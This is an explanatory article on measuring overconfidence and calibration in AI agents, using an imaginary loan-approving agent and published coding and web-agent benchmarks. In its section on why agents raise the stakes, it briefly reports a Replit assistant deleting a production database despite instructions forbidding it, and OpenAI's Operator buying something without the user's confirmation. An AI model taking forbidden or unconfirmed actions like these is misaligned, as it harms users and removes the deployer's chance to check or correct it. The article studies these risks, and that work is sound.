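# Overconfidence in AI agents and the limits deployers put on their authority

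## What does it mean for an AI agent to be overconfident?

An AI agent is overconfident when it expresses or acts on more certainty than its results justify. An agent is a language model (a program that generates text) that uses tools to take actions, such as querying a database, sending an email, running code or issuing a payment. It works over several steps, choosing each action based on what the previous one returned.

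An AI agent is overconfident when it is right less often than its stated confidence implies. If it reports complete certainty every time and gets nineteen decisions in twenty right, it is overconfident despite being a good decision-maker. A poor decision-maker that gets only six in ten right is not overconfident if it reports 60% confidence. The concern long predates language models. In 1950, Glenn Brier published a score for probabilistic weather forecasts that researchers still use.

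A lender might use an agent to handle consumer loan applications. The agent reads each application, with its payslips and credit file, and can either recommend a decision to a loan officer or approve or reject the application itself. The lender has 1,000 of the agent's decisions on record. The lender is the agent's deployer, the organisation that uses the agent and decides what it may do. The European Commission's *Article 3*, a page of definitions from the EU's AI Act, defines a deployer as any person or body "using an AI system under its authority", outside personal use. The Act uses "provider" for the company that develops the system and puts it on the market. In this example the lender, not the company behind the model, decides whether an approval may go out without a signature.

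An agent's authority is the set of actions it may take without approval, within limits on amount, scope and time. For example, a lending agent might be allowed to approve loans up to a fixed sum until the end of the quarter, but not to reject any applicants. An agent escalates a decision when it passes it to a person or a stronger system instead of acting on it.

Accuracy is the share of decisions that are correct. It is hard to measure for loans because a lender never finds out whether an applicant it turned away would have repaid. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026), a study of when language models act and when they hand over, therefore counts a loan prediction as correct if it matches the recorded human decision. The imaginary lender does the same, comparing the agent's decision with the one an experienced loan officer reached on the same file. This gives every application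 an answer to check against, although the officer's decision may itself be wrong.

An agent is calibrated if, at each level of confidence, its confidence matches how often it is correct. For example, 80% of the decisions to which it gives 80% confidence are correct. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) writes this condition as Pr(Z = 1 | C) = C, where C is the confidence and Z is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The condition applies to all the cases with a given confidence, so no single decision can satisfy or break it. An agent that gives 80% confidence to its decision on one application and gets it wrong may still be perfectly calibrated, since one in five such decisions should be wrong.

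An agent's overconfidence is its average confidence minus its accuracy, when the difference is positive. An agent with an average confidence of 90% and an accuracy of 80% is overconfident by ten percentage points. When the difference is negative, the agent is underconfident. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) measure overconfidence in coding agents the same way, subtracting the true success rate from the estimated chance of finishing a task.

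Because the figure is an average, it can hide errors that cancel out. Suppose a lending agent approves half of its applications with 90% confidence and rejects the other half with 70% confidence, and 80% of the decisions in each group are correct. Its average confidence and its accuracy are both 80%, so its overconfidence is zero. But it is ten points overconfident in its approvals and ten points underconfident in its rejections, and a lender that looked only at the overall figure would miss both errors.

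### Where confidence can be read

All of this assumes that there is a confidence figure to compare with the results. There are three places to look for one.

The plainest sign of an agent's confidence is what it states. A deployer can ask for a probability along with the decision, or show the model a proposed decision and ask how likely it is to be right. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) describes both practices. The agent can also state its confidence in words. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) ask for a whole number from 0 to 100 in one format and one of five labels, from "certain" down to "no idea", in another. Somebody has to decide what probability a label such as "fairly confident" stands for before anyone can compare it with an accuracy.

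When an AI agent states its confidence as a number, that number is generated text like the rest of its output, not a measurement. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, argues that a model learns how people express confidence but not how often they are right when they do so. That seems a fair warning, but the number may still be informative, because phrases that people use when unsure may well turn up more often on hard cases. This would need to be measured for each model.

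The second place is inside the model. A language model produces text in small units called tokens, each a word or part of a word, and assigns a probability to every token it might produce next. If the lender's agent has to reply with the single word "approve" or "reject", the probability on that word can serve as its confidence. Longer replies are harder. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, give the standard formula, in which the probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the ones before:

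p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

Here x is the input, y is the reply, and T is the reply's length in tokens. If a reply has twenty tokens, each with probability 0.95, the product is about 0.36, which is low even though no single token was in much doubt. The usual remedy is to take the T-th root of the product, which gives 0.95 in this case and makes short and long replies comparable.

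The probability a model assigns to its output applies to a particular wording rather than to the decision it expresses. "Approve" and "this loan should go ahead" are different strings with the same effect, so a model may strongly favour one outcome while splitting its probability among several phrasings of it. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with three ways of naming Paris as the capital of France. Most of the leading models also do not consistently expose these probabilities to outsiders (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026, *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*), so many deployers cannot use them to gauge a model's confidence.

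The third is what the agent does. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju observe that every action contains an implicit decision not to escalate. An agent that makes a tool call or commits a change has chosen to go ahead when it could have asked. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of whether agents discriminate when they act, makes this choice explicit in a lending prompt where the model plays a loan underwriter and may either decide at once or first request one more record, such as a reference or a verification. An agent that approves the loan straight away has acted as though the file were good enough.

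How much confidence an agent implies by acting depends on the penalty for a mistake. One format that Ghosh and colleagues use gives one point for a correct answer, deducts two for a wrong one and gives nothing for a pass. With a chance p of being right, answering earns p − 2(1 − p) points on average, which is above zero only when p is more than two thirds. An agent that follows the scoring and answers therefore implies at least that much confidence. The inference is much less reliable without a known scoring rule. An agent that approves a doubtful loan may have overestimated its chance of being right, or it may have estimated that chance correctly and given too little weight to the loss. These faults need different fixes, but the action looks the same in both cases.

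Researchers also use other methods, such as running a model several times on the same question and counting how often the answers agree, though on a task with many steps each repeat requires another full run.

An agent can be overconfident on one of these three readings and not on another. Suppose the lender's agent states 75% confidence, gives the token "approve" a probability of 0.98, and sends the approval without asking for a missing payslip. If it is right on three quarters of such files, its stated confidence is calibrated, its token probability is far too high, and its behaviour is probably reckless. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense ask that any evaluation of calibration make clear which signal it tests, and anyone who calls an agent overconfident should do the same. They also note that users and other software usually receive only the generated text. What the agent writes and does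 will generally matter more to a deployer than its token probabilities.

### Calibration and discrimination

An agent can be calibrated and still give no help in finding its mistakes. For example, an agent that gets 70 of every 100 loan applications right and attaches 70% confidence to each is perfectly calibrated, a case that Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense also use. If a loan officer has time to recheck 30 of the 100 files, the identical confidence scores don't help identify the 30 wrong ones. The officer has to choose at random and will find about nine of them.

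This agent lacks discrimination, which is how well confidence separates correct decisions from wrong ones, regardless of how high the confidence is overall. A second agent might also be right on 70 files in 100, but give 90% confidence to each correct decision and 80% to each wrong one. Its average confidence is 87%, so it is overconfident by 17 points, and anyone who took its figures at face value would expect 13 errors rather than 30. But an officer who rechecks every file marked 80% will find all 30. No real agent sorts its errors this cleanly, but the example shows that an agent can get the order of its confidence figures right without getting their level right, or the reverse.

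Lin and colleagues trace the distinction between calibration and refinement to DeGroot and Fienberg, who drew it in 1983. Ghosh and colleagues compare an agent that always reports the same confidence to a forecaster who always predicts the historical average. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, this forecaster announces a 30% chance of rain every morning. Over a year, the forecast closely matches how often it rains, but it doesn't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella.

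Deployers need both calibration and discrimination. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that poor calibration leads users to trust an agent too much or to defer when they don't need to, while discrimination makes it possible to set a cut-off for accepting the agent's work. At the lender, calibration helps staff estimate how many bad approvals to expect in a month, and discrimination helps them choose which files to pull.

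### Why agents raise the stakes

Overconfidence is a problem in chatbots too, because people act on wrong answers that sound certain. But a chatbot's answer normally changes nothing until a person acts on it, and that person may hesitate or look it up. An agent can make the change itself. Oh et al. list costly bookings, database changes and irreversible commands among the things agents now do. If the lender's agent only recommends loans, an overconfident approval goes to an officer first, but if the agent can approve them itself, the applicant may have the money before anyone opens the file.

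Two incidents from 2025, both cited by Rabanser and colleagues, show actions taking effect in this way. An AI assistant from Replit, a programming tools company, deleted a production database despite instructions that forbade it. Operator, an agent from OpenAI, made a purchase without getting the user's confirmation. Neither is clear evidence of overconfidence, since nobody can tell from the events alone what confidence, if any, either system would have stated. But they do show how little opportunity people can have to check an agent's actions before they take effect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise says that agents' autonomy makes it harder for people to intervene before a failure causes harm.

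Agents also work in sequences, with each step building on the ones before. Suppose the lender's agent misreads a fortnightly payslip as a weekly one, with nothing to suggest a mistake, and so records double the applicant's actual income. The affordability calculation that follows is arithmetically correct, the application passes the check against lending policy, and the written rationale is consistent. If asked at the end how sure it is, the agent may report high confidence, and every step after the misreading would seem to justify it.

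While a chatbot's confidence applies to one answer, Bouchard and Chauhan (2026) write in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* that an agent's applies to the whole interaction, including its clarifying questions, tool calls and intermediate decisions. Kaddour and colleagues make the same shift, replacing the probability that a model knows an answer with the probability that it succeeds at a task. An agent can be highly confident in each step and still have poor odds of completing the task. If ten steps each succeed 95% of the time, independently, all ten succeed only about 60% of the time.

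Multiplying the confidences of separate steps assumes that their errors are independent. This is a large assumption, and when it fails the product can be too low or too high. Suppose two steps are each right on 90% of files, and each has a calibrated confidence of 90%. The product is 81%. If the errors always fall on the same files, perhaps because bad scans spoil both steps, both steps are right on 90% of files. If the errors never fall on the same file, both are right on 80%. Lin and colleagues prove that calibrated steps do not guarantee a calibrated estimate for the task, using a single coin toss that decides both steps. Each step succeeds half the time, and the two can succeed together half the time or never, but the product of their confidences is a quarter in either case. The argument assumes that a failed step cannot be corrected later. Some agents do retry a failed call or revise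 a plan, so for them a wrong step need not make the whole task fail.

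## How is the gap between confidence and accuracy measured?

To measure the gap, a deployer needs to know how confident the agent was in each decision and whether the decision was right, and it usually has to collect this data itself. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All nine list results on dozens of capability and safety tests, but none includes calibration results, though they note that they may have missed isolated cases.

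The imaginary lender asks its agent to state its confidence in every decision as a percentage, and compares each decision with the loan officer's. It then groups the decisions by stated confidence and counts how many in each group were correct. The agent has stated only three different percentages, so there are three groups.

| Stated confidence | Decisions | Correct | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
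|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 600 | 504 | 84% | +11 points |
| 80% | 300 | 225 | 75% | +5 points |
| 60% | 100 | 62 | 62% | −2 points |
| All (average 87.0%) | 1,000 | 791 | 79.1% | +7.9 points |

The average confidence in the last row is (600 × 95% + 300 × 80% + 100 × 60%) ÷ 1,000 = 87.0%.

A reliability diagram plots each group in the table as a point, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. A perfectly calibrated agent's points lie on the diagonal, where the two are equal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. The lender's points are at (95, 84), (80, 75) and (60, 62), so two lie below the line and one just above it. The largest gap is at 95%, where the lender would be most tempted to skip a check. A plain diagram doesn't show that one point represents 600 decisions and another only 100, so it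 helps to print the group sizes beside it.

Measuring an agent that uses many different percentages requires wider groups, such as one for everything between 90% and 100%. *Walking Through Uncertainty* (2026), a study of models that take audio input, uses groups with about the same number of cases. Bands of equal width can leave some groups almost empty, and the accuracy of a nearly empty group is mostly chance. Equal-sized groups help less when an agent repeats a few round numbers. The lender can't divide its 600 decisions at 95% into smaller groups, because they all have the same confidence.

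### Four figures from one table

Researchers usually summarize the diagram with one or more numbers. In the formulas below, N is the number of decisions, cᵢ is the confidence stated for decision i (as a fraction), zᵢ is 1 if that decision was correct and 0 if it was wrong, and Σ denotes a sum.

The simplest figure is overconfidence, which keeps its sign:

Overconfidence = (1/N) × Σ (cᵢ − zᵢ)

For the lender, average confidence minus accuracy is 0.870 − 0.791 = 0.079, or 7.9 percentage points. The sign of the difference shows whether confidence is too high or too low overall, but overconfidence in some cases cancels underconfidence in others.

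The expected calibration error (ECE) prevents the cancelling by ignoring the sign of the gap in each group b:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |conf_b − acc_b|

Here n_b is the number of decisions in the group, and conf_b and acc_b are its average confidence and its accuracy. The lender's ECE is 0.6 × 0.11 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.066 + 0.015 + 0.002 = 0.083. This is slightly more than the overconfidence because the two-point gap in the 60% group adds to the total instead of reducing it. ECE does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, so an agent that is ten points underconfident in every group has the same ECE as one that is ten points overconfident.

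ECE also depends on how decisions are grouped. If the lender combined its 80% and 60% groups, the new group would have an average confidence of 75% and an accuracy of 71.75%, and the ECE would fall to 0.079 even though the agent hadn't changed. Grouping can also affect which method looks better. Ghosh and colleagues compared stated confidence with a probe, which estimates confidence from a model's internal activity, on the same 842 questions. With fifteen groups, stated confidence had an ECE of 0.037 and the probe 0.050. With ten groups, the figures were 0.033 and 0.034, which almost eliminated stated confidence's lead.

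Small samples inflate ECE. *V-ECE* (2026) explains that the grouped estimate is positive even for a perfectly calibrated model, because random variation moves each group's accuracy away from its confidence. If the lender's agent were perfectly calibrated and used the same mix of percentages, 1,000 decisions would still give an ECE of about 0.014 on average, and 100 decisions would give about 0.04. The lender's 0.083 is far too large to be this kind of noise, but the same figure from 100 decisions would be weaker evidence of miscalibration.

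The Brier score needs no groups. It is the average squared distance between confidence and result:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (cᵢ − zᵢ)²

Lower is better. A correct decision at 95% adds only 0.05² = 0.0025, while a wrong one adds 0.95² = 0.9025. The lender's total comes from three sums:

- At 95%: 504 × 0.0025 + 96 × 0.9025 = 87.90
- At 80%: 225 × 0.04 + 75 × 0.64 = 57.00
- At 60%: 62 × 0.16 + 38 × 0.36 = 23.60

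These add up to 168.5, and dividing by 1,000 gives 0.1685. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so an agent gets the best expected score by stating its true chance of being right.

The number is hard to interpret without a comparison. An agent with the same accuracy that stated 79.1% on every file would score 0.791 × 0.209 = 0.165, slightly better than the lender's agent. A formula from 1973 by Allan Murphy, which Lin and colleagues include in their survey, helps explain this. It splits the score into three parts:

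Brier score = reliability − resolution + base-rate term

Reliability is the average squared gap between each group's confidence and its accuracy. Resolution is the average squared distance between each group's accuracy and the overall accuracy, so it is higher when an agent separates easy files from hard ones. The base-rate term depends only on overall accuracy. For the lender, reliability minus resolution plus the base-rate term is 0.0081 − 0.0049 + 0.1653 = 0.1685. The agent's overconfidence worsens its score more than its ability to separate the files improves it.

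The Brier score combines all three parts into one total, so a poor score doesn't show which part caused it. It can still show a difference that ECE misses. On the 842 questions from Ghosh and colleagues, stated confidence had a lower ECE than the probe but a worse Brier score (0.171 against 0.152), because it separated right answers from wrong ones less well. A deployer that looked only at ECE would have picked the less useful signal.

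AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination alone. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct decision has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half:

AUROC = Pr(c⁺ > c⁻) + ½ × Pr(c⁺ = c⁻)

Here c⁺ is the confidence in the correct decision and c⁻ is the confidence in the wrong one. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. The lender's 791 correct and 209 wrong decisions form 791 × 209 = 165,319 pairs. The correct decision has higher confidence in 504 × (75 + 38) + 225 × 38 = 65,502 pairs, and the two are tied in 504 × 96 + 225 × 75 + 62 × 38 = 67,615. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is (65,502 + 33,807.5) ÷ 165,319, or about 0.60.

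An AUROC of 0.60 is weak. A loan officer who rechecked all 100 files that the agent rated at 60% confidence would find 38 of the 209 errors, while the files rated at 95% contain 96. AUROC also doesn't measure the level of confidence, so the agent would still score 0.60 if it lowered every percentage by 30 points.

When an agent uses only a few percentages, successes and failures can often have the same confidence, so the way a formula handles ties affects the score. The formula that Rabanser and colleagues print for agents counts only the pairs in which the success has strictly higher confidence than the failure. Applied literally to the lender's table, it gives 0.40, which looks worse than chance. They also subtract ECE and the Brier score from 1 so that higher is better, which would turn the lender's figures into 0.917 and about 0.83. Both conventions are worth checking before comparing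 published results.

### Measuring confidence over a whole task

An agent's measured overconfidence can depend on when it is asked for its confidence. *CALIBER* (2026) points out that, even for a single answer, confidence stated before the model reasons can depend only on the question, while confidence stated afterwards can also depend on the reasoning. A long task has many more points at which to ask. Kaddour and colleagues asked coding agents for a probability of success before any work began, at 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps, and once a finished change to the code was available. On one task, involving a web browser's dark mode, the estimate was 45% beforehand and 82% after the agent had seen the proposed change, which failed.

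Early and late estimates suit different decisions. A lender might use an early estimate to decide whether to give the agent a file at all, and a late one to decide whether to send out an approval. A table that mixed the two would be hard to use for either decision. Late estimates may also have their own bias. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that three ways of asking for confidence produced estimates well above the agents' actual accuracy, and suggests that an agent which has already committed to an action tends to justify it instead of criticising it. This explanation is an interpretation, since the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

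Calibration is also harder to measure for estimates made during a task, because the set of tasks changes over time. Only runs that last forty steps have an estimate at step forty, and they may well be the harder ones. Lin and colleagues therefore ask for calibration at each checkpoint separately, among the runs that reach it. If a deployer pools all the checkpoints, good calibration early in the runs can hide overconfidence near the end.

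Success is also harder to define over many steps. Suppose the lender's agent misreads a payslip, but the applicant earns so much that both the agent and the officer approve the loan. The decision counts as correct despite the failed step. Scoring each step would catch the mistake, but somebody would have to label every step. Lin and colleagues also note that whether a step achieved its goal may depend on what happens later. According to *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, the choice of test for correctness can substantially change which method of estimating confidence performs best.

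One run per task may not be enough to tell whether an agent's confidence matches its accuracy. An agent might approve the same file in seven of ten runs and reject it in the other three. If approval is correct, the right confidence is 70%, but a table with one run per file records only a success or a failure. *Walking Through Uncertainty* compares confidence with an estimate of how often the model gets a question right, which avoids this problem but takes more runs.

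The wording of the prompt also affects the confidence a model states. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) separately reworded the request for an answer and the request for confidence on four sets of factual questions. Its robustness score for stated confidence averaged 0.986 when the answer request changed and 0.913 when the confidence request changed, and smaller models were less consistent. However, *Look It Up* (2025) gave GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet two equivalent confidence instructions on 100 questions, and the resulting confidence figures correlated at 0.84 to 0.88.

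That correlation suggests that the order of the figures is stable, but it doesn't show that their level is. If a new wording lowered every figure by ten points, the correlation would be perfect and the measured overconfidence would still fall by ten points. Larger changes in wording can shift the figures much further. For one failed fix to a library website, Kaddour and colleagues got an estimate of 85% from an ordinary review and 25% from a prompt that told the reviewer to look for bugs. An overconfidence figure therefore applies only to an agent with a particular prompt, and a deployer that edits the prompt should measure again.

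Agent tests also tend to be small because each task takes a full run. Kaddour and colleagues used 100 tasks, with runs of up to about 15 minutes. They report an AUROC of 0.62 for the estimates GPT-5.2-Codex made before the task. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.50 to 0.75, so those estimates may have been no better than chance.

The shortage is most serious in the high-confidence group, since these are the decisions a deployer would most like to stop checking. Suppose an agent gives 99% confidence to 30 decisions and gets them all right. An agent with a true accuracy of only 95% would do the same about one time in five. To show with 95% statistical confidence that the error rate is below 1%, a deployer would need 299 correct decisions in a row. The lender has more data for its 95% group, which contains 600 decisions. The margin of error on their accuracy is about three points either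 way, so the gap of eleven points is real. In the 60% group the margin is nearly ten points, so the apparent underconfidence of two points could easily be due to chance.

None of the four figures accounts for how much harm a mistake does. Wrongly approving a $500 loan counts as much as wrongly approving a $50,000 loan with the same confidence. A single disastrous action among 1,000 changes accuracy by at most a tenth of a percentage point. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that models can take actions to which they assign very low probabilities, and that standard calibration metrics will not detect these actions. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm the other 1% would still have a good average.

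One alternative is to average only the worst cases. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) uses conditional value-at-risk, which at the 95% level is the average loss over the worst 5% of cases. If the loss is the Brier penalty, the lender's worst 50 decisions are all errors made at 95% confidence, and their average loss is 0.90, compared with 0.17 across all decisions. This measure highlights confident mistakes, but the lender would still have to include the money at stake in the loss to distinguish a small bad loan from a large one.

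### When the outcome is late or missing

The lender's table uses the officer's decision as the right answer. But the lender's business depends on whether borrowers repay, which takes far longer to find out. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) analyses Spanish microloan records in which a loan counts as bad after at least three consecutive months of delinquency. A loan that runs for several years can go bad near its end, and by then the lender may have changed the model, the prompt or its lending policy. A lender that can't wait might count every loan still in good standing as repaid, but this makes its approvals look better than they will turn out to be.

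A lender never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, in which earlier decisions determine which cases have a known outcome. In Mansouri's dataset of 390,644 applications made in 2012 to LendingClub, an American online lender, only 53,367, or about one in seven, had a known repayment outcome.

Missing outcomes hide some errors more than others. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes this problem from his work for a microlending company. Repayment records showed whether the AI system would have been right to refuse a loan that an officer approved, but there were no such records for loans that the officer refused and the system would have approved. A lender testing an agent against past files therefore cannot see the defaults that the agent's extra approvals would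 have caused. Once the agent makes the decisions itself, the lender can see those defaults but can no longer see which of the agent's rejections were mistaken.

The easiest response is to measure accuracy only on accepted loans. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research showing that this systematically misrepresents accuracy for all applicants. Kozodoi and colleagues could measure the problem because the lender had approved 1,967 applications at random. Of these, 66% went bad, compared with 39% of the loans it accepted in the usual way. In their simulation, where every outcome was available, the estimate from accepted applicants was that 1.4% of the model's approvals would go bad, but the true rate for new applicants was about 21%.

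The choice between models can change when rejected applicants are included. Mansouri found that one of three models had the lowest average loss in the worst 5% of cases on LendingClub's accepted loans, but the highest when he estimated losses for all applicants. That estimate assumes that rejected applicants would have repaid as often as accepted ones with the same recorded characteristics. It also relies on extrapolation for the 180,903 applications with credit scores below 660, a range with no issued loans.

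Approving applicants at random is the most direct test, but it is expensive. Two thirds of the loans in the Spanish sample went bad, and the borrowers presumably suffered as well as the lender. A lender could limit the damage by excluding the riskiest applicants, but the results would then not cover everyone who applies.

Another approach is to estimate the missing outcomes statistically. Lenders call this reject inference, and *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes versions that reweight accepted cases or extrapolate from them. Reweighting gives more influence to accepted applicants who resemble rejected ones. It fails when no accepted applicant is similar enough or when loan officers relied on information that isn't in the file. Kozodoi and colleagues propose a Bayesian method that takes each rejected applicant's probability of default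 from an earlier scoring model, repeatedly draws random outcomes from those probabilities and averages the results. They compared each method's estimate of a scoring model's AUROC with the AUROC measured on the randomly approved loans. The typical error was 0.123 when they ignored rejected applicants, 0.128 with reweighting and 0.011 with the Bayesian method.

The Bayesian result is impressive, but the method inherits the mistakes of the earlier scoring model. When that model was badly wrong in the simulations, the method was less accurate but still did better than ignoring rejected applicants. It comes from work on conventional scoring models, so using it for an agent's stated confidence would need a separate test.

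Differences between loan officers also provide evidence. A lenient officer approves some applicants whom a stricter one would refuse, and if files are assigned at random, those loans show whether such applicants repay. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) builds on this idea and tests it on 10,459 approved home-loan applications, deliberately hiding some of the known outcomes. The approach would mislead a lender that sends difficult files to senior staff, because those staff would see different applicants. It also can't show with certainty whether applicants refused by every officer would have repaid.

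A lender can also leave the missing outcomes unknown and calculate how much they could matter. D'Amour explains a method by Ben-Michael and colleagues that sets bounds on the difference in accuracy between an AI system and human decision-makers. The outcomes are unknown for applications that the officers refused and the system would approve. If these are 5% of all applications, they could make the system five percentage points more accurate than the officers or five points less. Data from a trial with two groups of officers can narrow the range, because each group reveals some outcomes that the other does not.

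Expert review of a sample of files avoids the wait, but the officer's mistakes can bias the result in either direction. Suppose the agent is right on 80% of files and the officer on 95%. If their errors are unrelated, they agree on 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 77% of files, and the agent looks more overconfident than it is. If the officer is wrong only on files the agent also gets wrong, perhaps because a forged payslip fools both, they agree on 85% and the agent looks more accurate than it is. Officers who see the agent's decision first may also agree with it too readily, so they should decide before seeing it.

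The choice of files can also bias the result. If the lender reviewed only the agent's 100 least confident decisions, it would find 62% accuracy against 60% confidence and might conclude that the agent was slightly too cautious. Sampling 100 files from each of the three confidence groups would give more reliable figures for the small groups, but pooling the 300 results without weighting would give an accuracy of about 74%. The lender has to weight each group by its share of all decisions to recover the overall accuracy of 79.1%.

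Choosing carefully which cases to review can greatly reduce the number of reviews needed. Mansouri hid known repayment outcomes in the LendingClub data, then uncovered them starting with those that could most reduce uncertainty about the worst losses. Uncovering about 16% of the hidden outcomes removed a median of 61% of that uncertainty, while uncovering the same number at random removed 16%. These outcomes already existed, but for an applicant who never received a loan, a reviewer can only give another opinion about what would have happened.

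## How overconfident are agents on long tasks?

Coding tasks don't have the lender's problem of missing outcomes, because tests can show whether a finished change works. Kaddour and colleagues drew their 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of substantial changes to software projects. The changes average 107 lines across about four files. GPT-5.2-Codex solved 35% of the tasks, Gemini 3 Pro 22% and Claude Opus 4.5 27%.

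A separate agent built on the same model estimated each attempt's chance of success before, during and after the work. It first saw only the task and the existing code, then the attempt so far, and finally the finished change. It could read and search the files but could not run the tests.

| Average estimate of success | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
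| A quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Halfway through | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Three quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After the work, ordinary review | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After the work, bug-finding review | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| **Tasks actually solved** | **35%** | **22%** | **27%** |

The figures for the first row and the bug-finding review come from adding the reported overconfidence to the success rate, so rounding may have shifted them by a point.

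Only one of the 18 estimates was below the true success rate. After an ordinary review, the estimates were too high by 38 points for GPT, 55 for Gemini and 34 for Claude. A success rate measured on 100 tasks has a margin of error of about nine points, which is far too small to explain these gaps.

Most of the large errors were overestimates. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed attempts were 70% or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for successful attempts were below 30%. An agent that gave high estimates to every attempt would produce the same imbalance, so these figures don't show that failing made the agents more confident.

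After an ordinary review, the agents' AUROC was close to the 0.5 expected from chance, at 0.58 for GPT, 0.51 for Gemini and 0.55 for Claude. All three scored slightly higher before the work, when they had less information (0.62, 0.53 and 0.64). The difference could be luck, because the intervals are wide. Claude's run from 0.49 to 0.78 before the work and from 0.42 to 0.67 after it.

A second opinion from another model would not have helped much either. In 87% of cases, the three models agreed before the work on whether a task would succeed, counting an estimate above 50% as a prediction of success. Only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

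### Losing confidence during the work

In this study, a deployer that tried to catch failures early by stopping runs when confidence fell would have stopped successful runs about as often as failing ones. Confidence fell over the course of 71% of GPT's attempts and 97% of Claude's, but it fell whether or not the attempt was going to succeed. The average estimates for successes and failures stayed within five points of each other, and Claude's confidence fell slightly further on its successes (46 points) than on its failures (38 points).

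Gemini was a partial exception. Its AUROC rose from 0.49 at the quarter mark to 0.64 at the halfway point and stayed there, but its estimates were still 45 points too high near the end.

### Asking the agent to find bugs

When Kaddour and colleagues told the reviewer to look for bugs before giving an estimate, expected calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. The share of failed attempts that received an estimate of 70% or more fell from 72% to 45%. The reviews took nearly twice as many steps and cost $0.52 per task, up from $0.23.

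The failed library-website fix shows how prompting a reviewer to find bugs can help. The ordinary reviewer saw a plausible one-line addition that matched the surrounding code. The bug-finding reviewer followed the data further and noticed that a later function would still omit the new field.

However, lowering every estimate improves ECE for any overconfident agent, even if the reviewer hasn't become better at spotting failures. This seems to have happened with GPT, whose estimates fell by 11 points on successful attempts and 12 points on failed ones. Gemini's fell by 5 points on successes and 18 on failures, and Claude's by 8 and 16. Those two models may have found more faults, but neither difference is statistically significant.

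For GPT, a simple statistical correction called Platt scaling gave better-calibrated estimates than the bug-finding prompt. It fits an S-shaped curve that converts stated confidence into the success rate observed at that level. Applied to the ordinary reviews, it gave an ECE of 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-finding prompt. But it leaves the order of the estimates unchanged, so the correction didn't make it any easier to pick out the failures.

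### Research, shopping and customer service

In their reliability study, Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require several steps of web browsing, file handling and calculation, and τ-bench simulates airline customers who want to book, change or cancel flights. Each agent attempted every task five times and then rated its confidence in its work from 0 to 100, with its full record in view.

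Earlier research had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, leaving 26 usable. Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration improved noticeably when they removed those 24 tasks, so other benchmarks with bad answer keys may also exaggerate overconfidence.

Newer models were better calibrated, especially those in the Claude family. Discrimination improved less consistently. It generally rose on τ-bench but barely changed on GAIA, where some of the most recent models did worse than older ones. Models that reason at length before answering were not significantly more predictable on GAIA either.

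Every agent was severely overconfident on τ-bench, and only the newer Claude models showed modest gains in calibration. Rabanser and colleagues also tested whether accuracy rose when they kept only the tasks an agent was most confident about. On τ-bench, this was no better than keeping tasks at random for most models, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 had a modest advantage. Most models did gain some accuracy on GAIA, so an agent's confidence can be informative on some kinds of work but not others.

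*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* found a similar split between tasks. It tested GPT-5.1 and four open models on simulated online shopping, household chores described in text, and copies of real websites. GPT-5.1 was overconfident on every benchmark with every prompt, with an ECE between 0.24 and 0.66. The paper concludes that GPT-5.1's confidence is useful for ranking tasks but not as a probability. The ranking claim holds for shopping and household chores, where the model's final confidence had an AUROC of 0.86 and 0.85 with the simplest prompt. On the website tasks the AUROC was 0.42, so ranking by confidence would not have helped.

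A high AUROC may not come from the agent's judgement. On the household chores, one formula combined the agent's confidence at every step of a run into a single score and reached an AUROC of 0.91. With random numbers in place of the agent's confidence, the same formula reached 0.92. It gives longer runs lower scores, and failed runs tend to be longer, so it was mostly measuring length.

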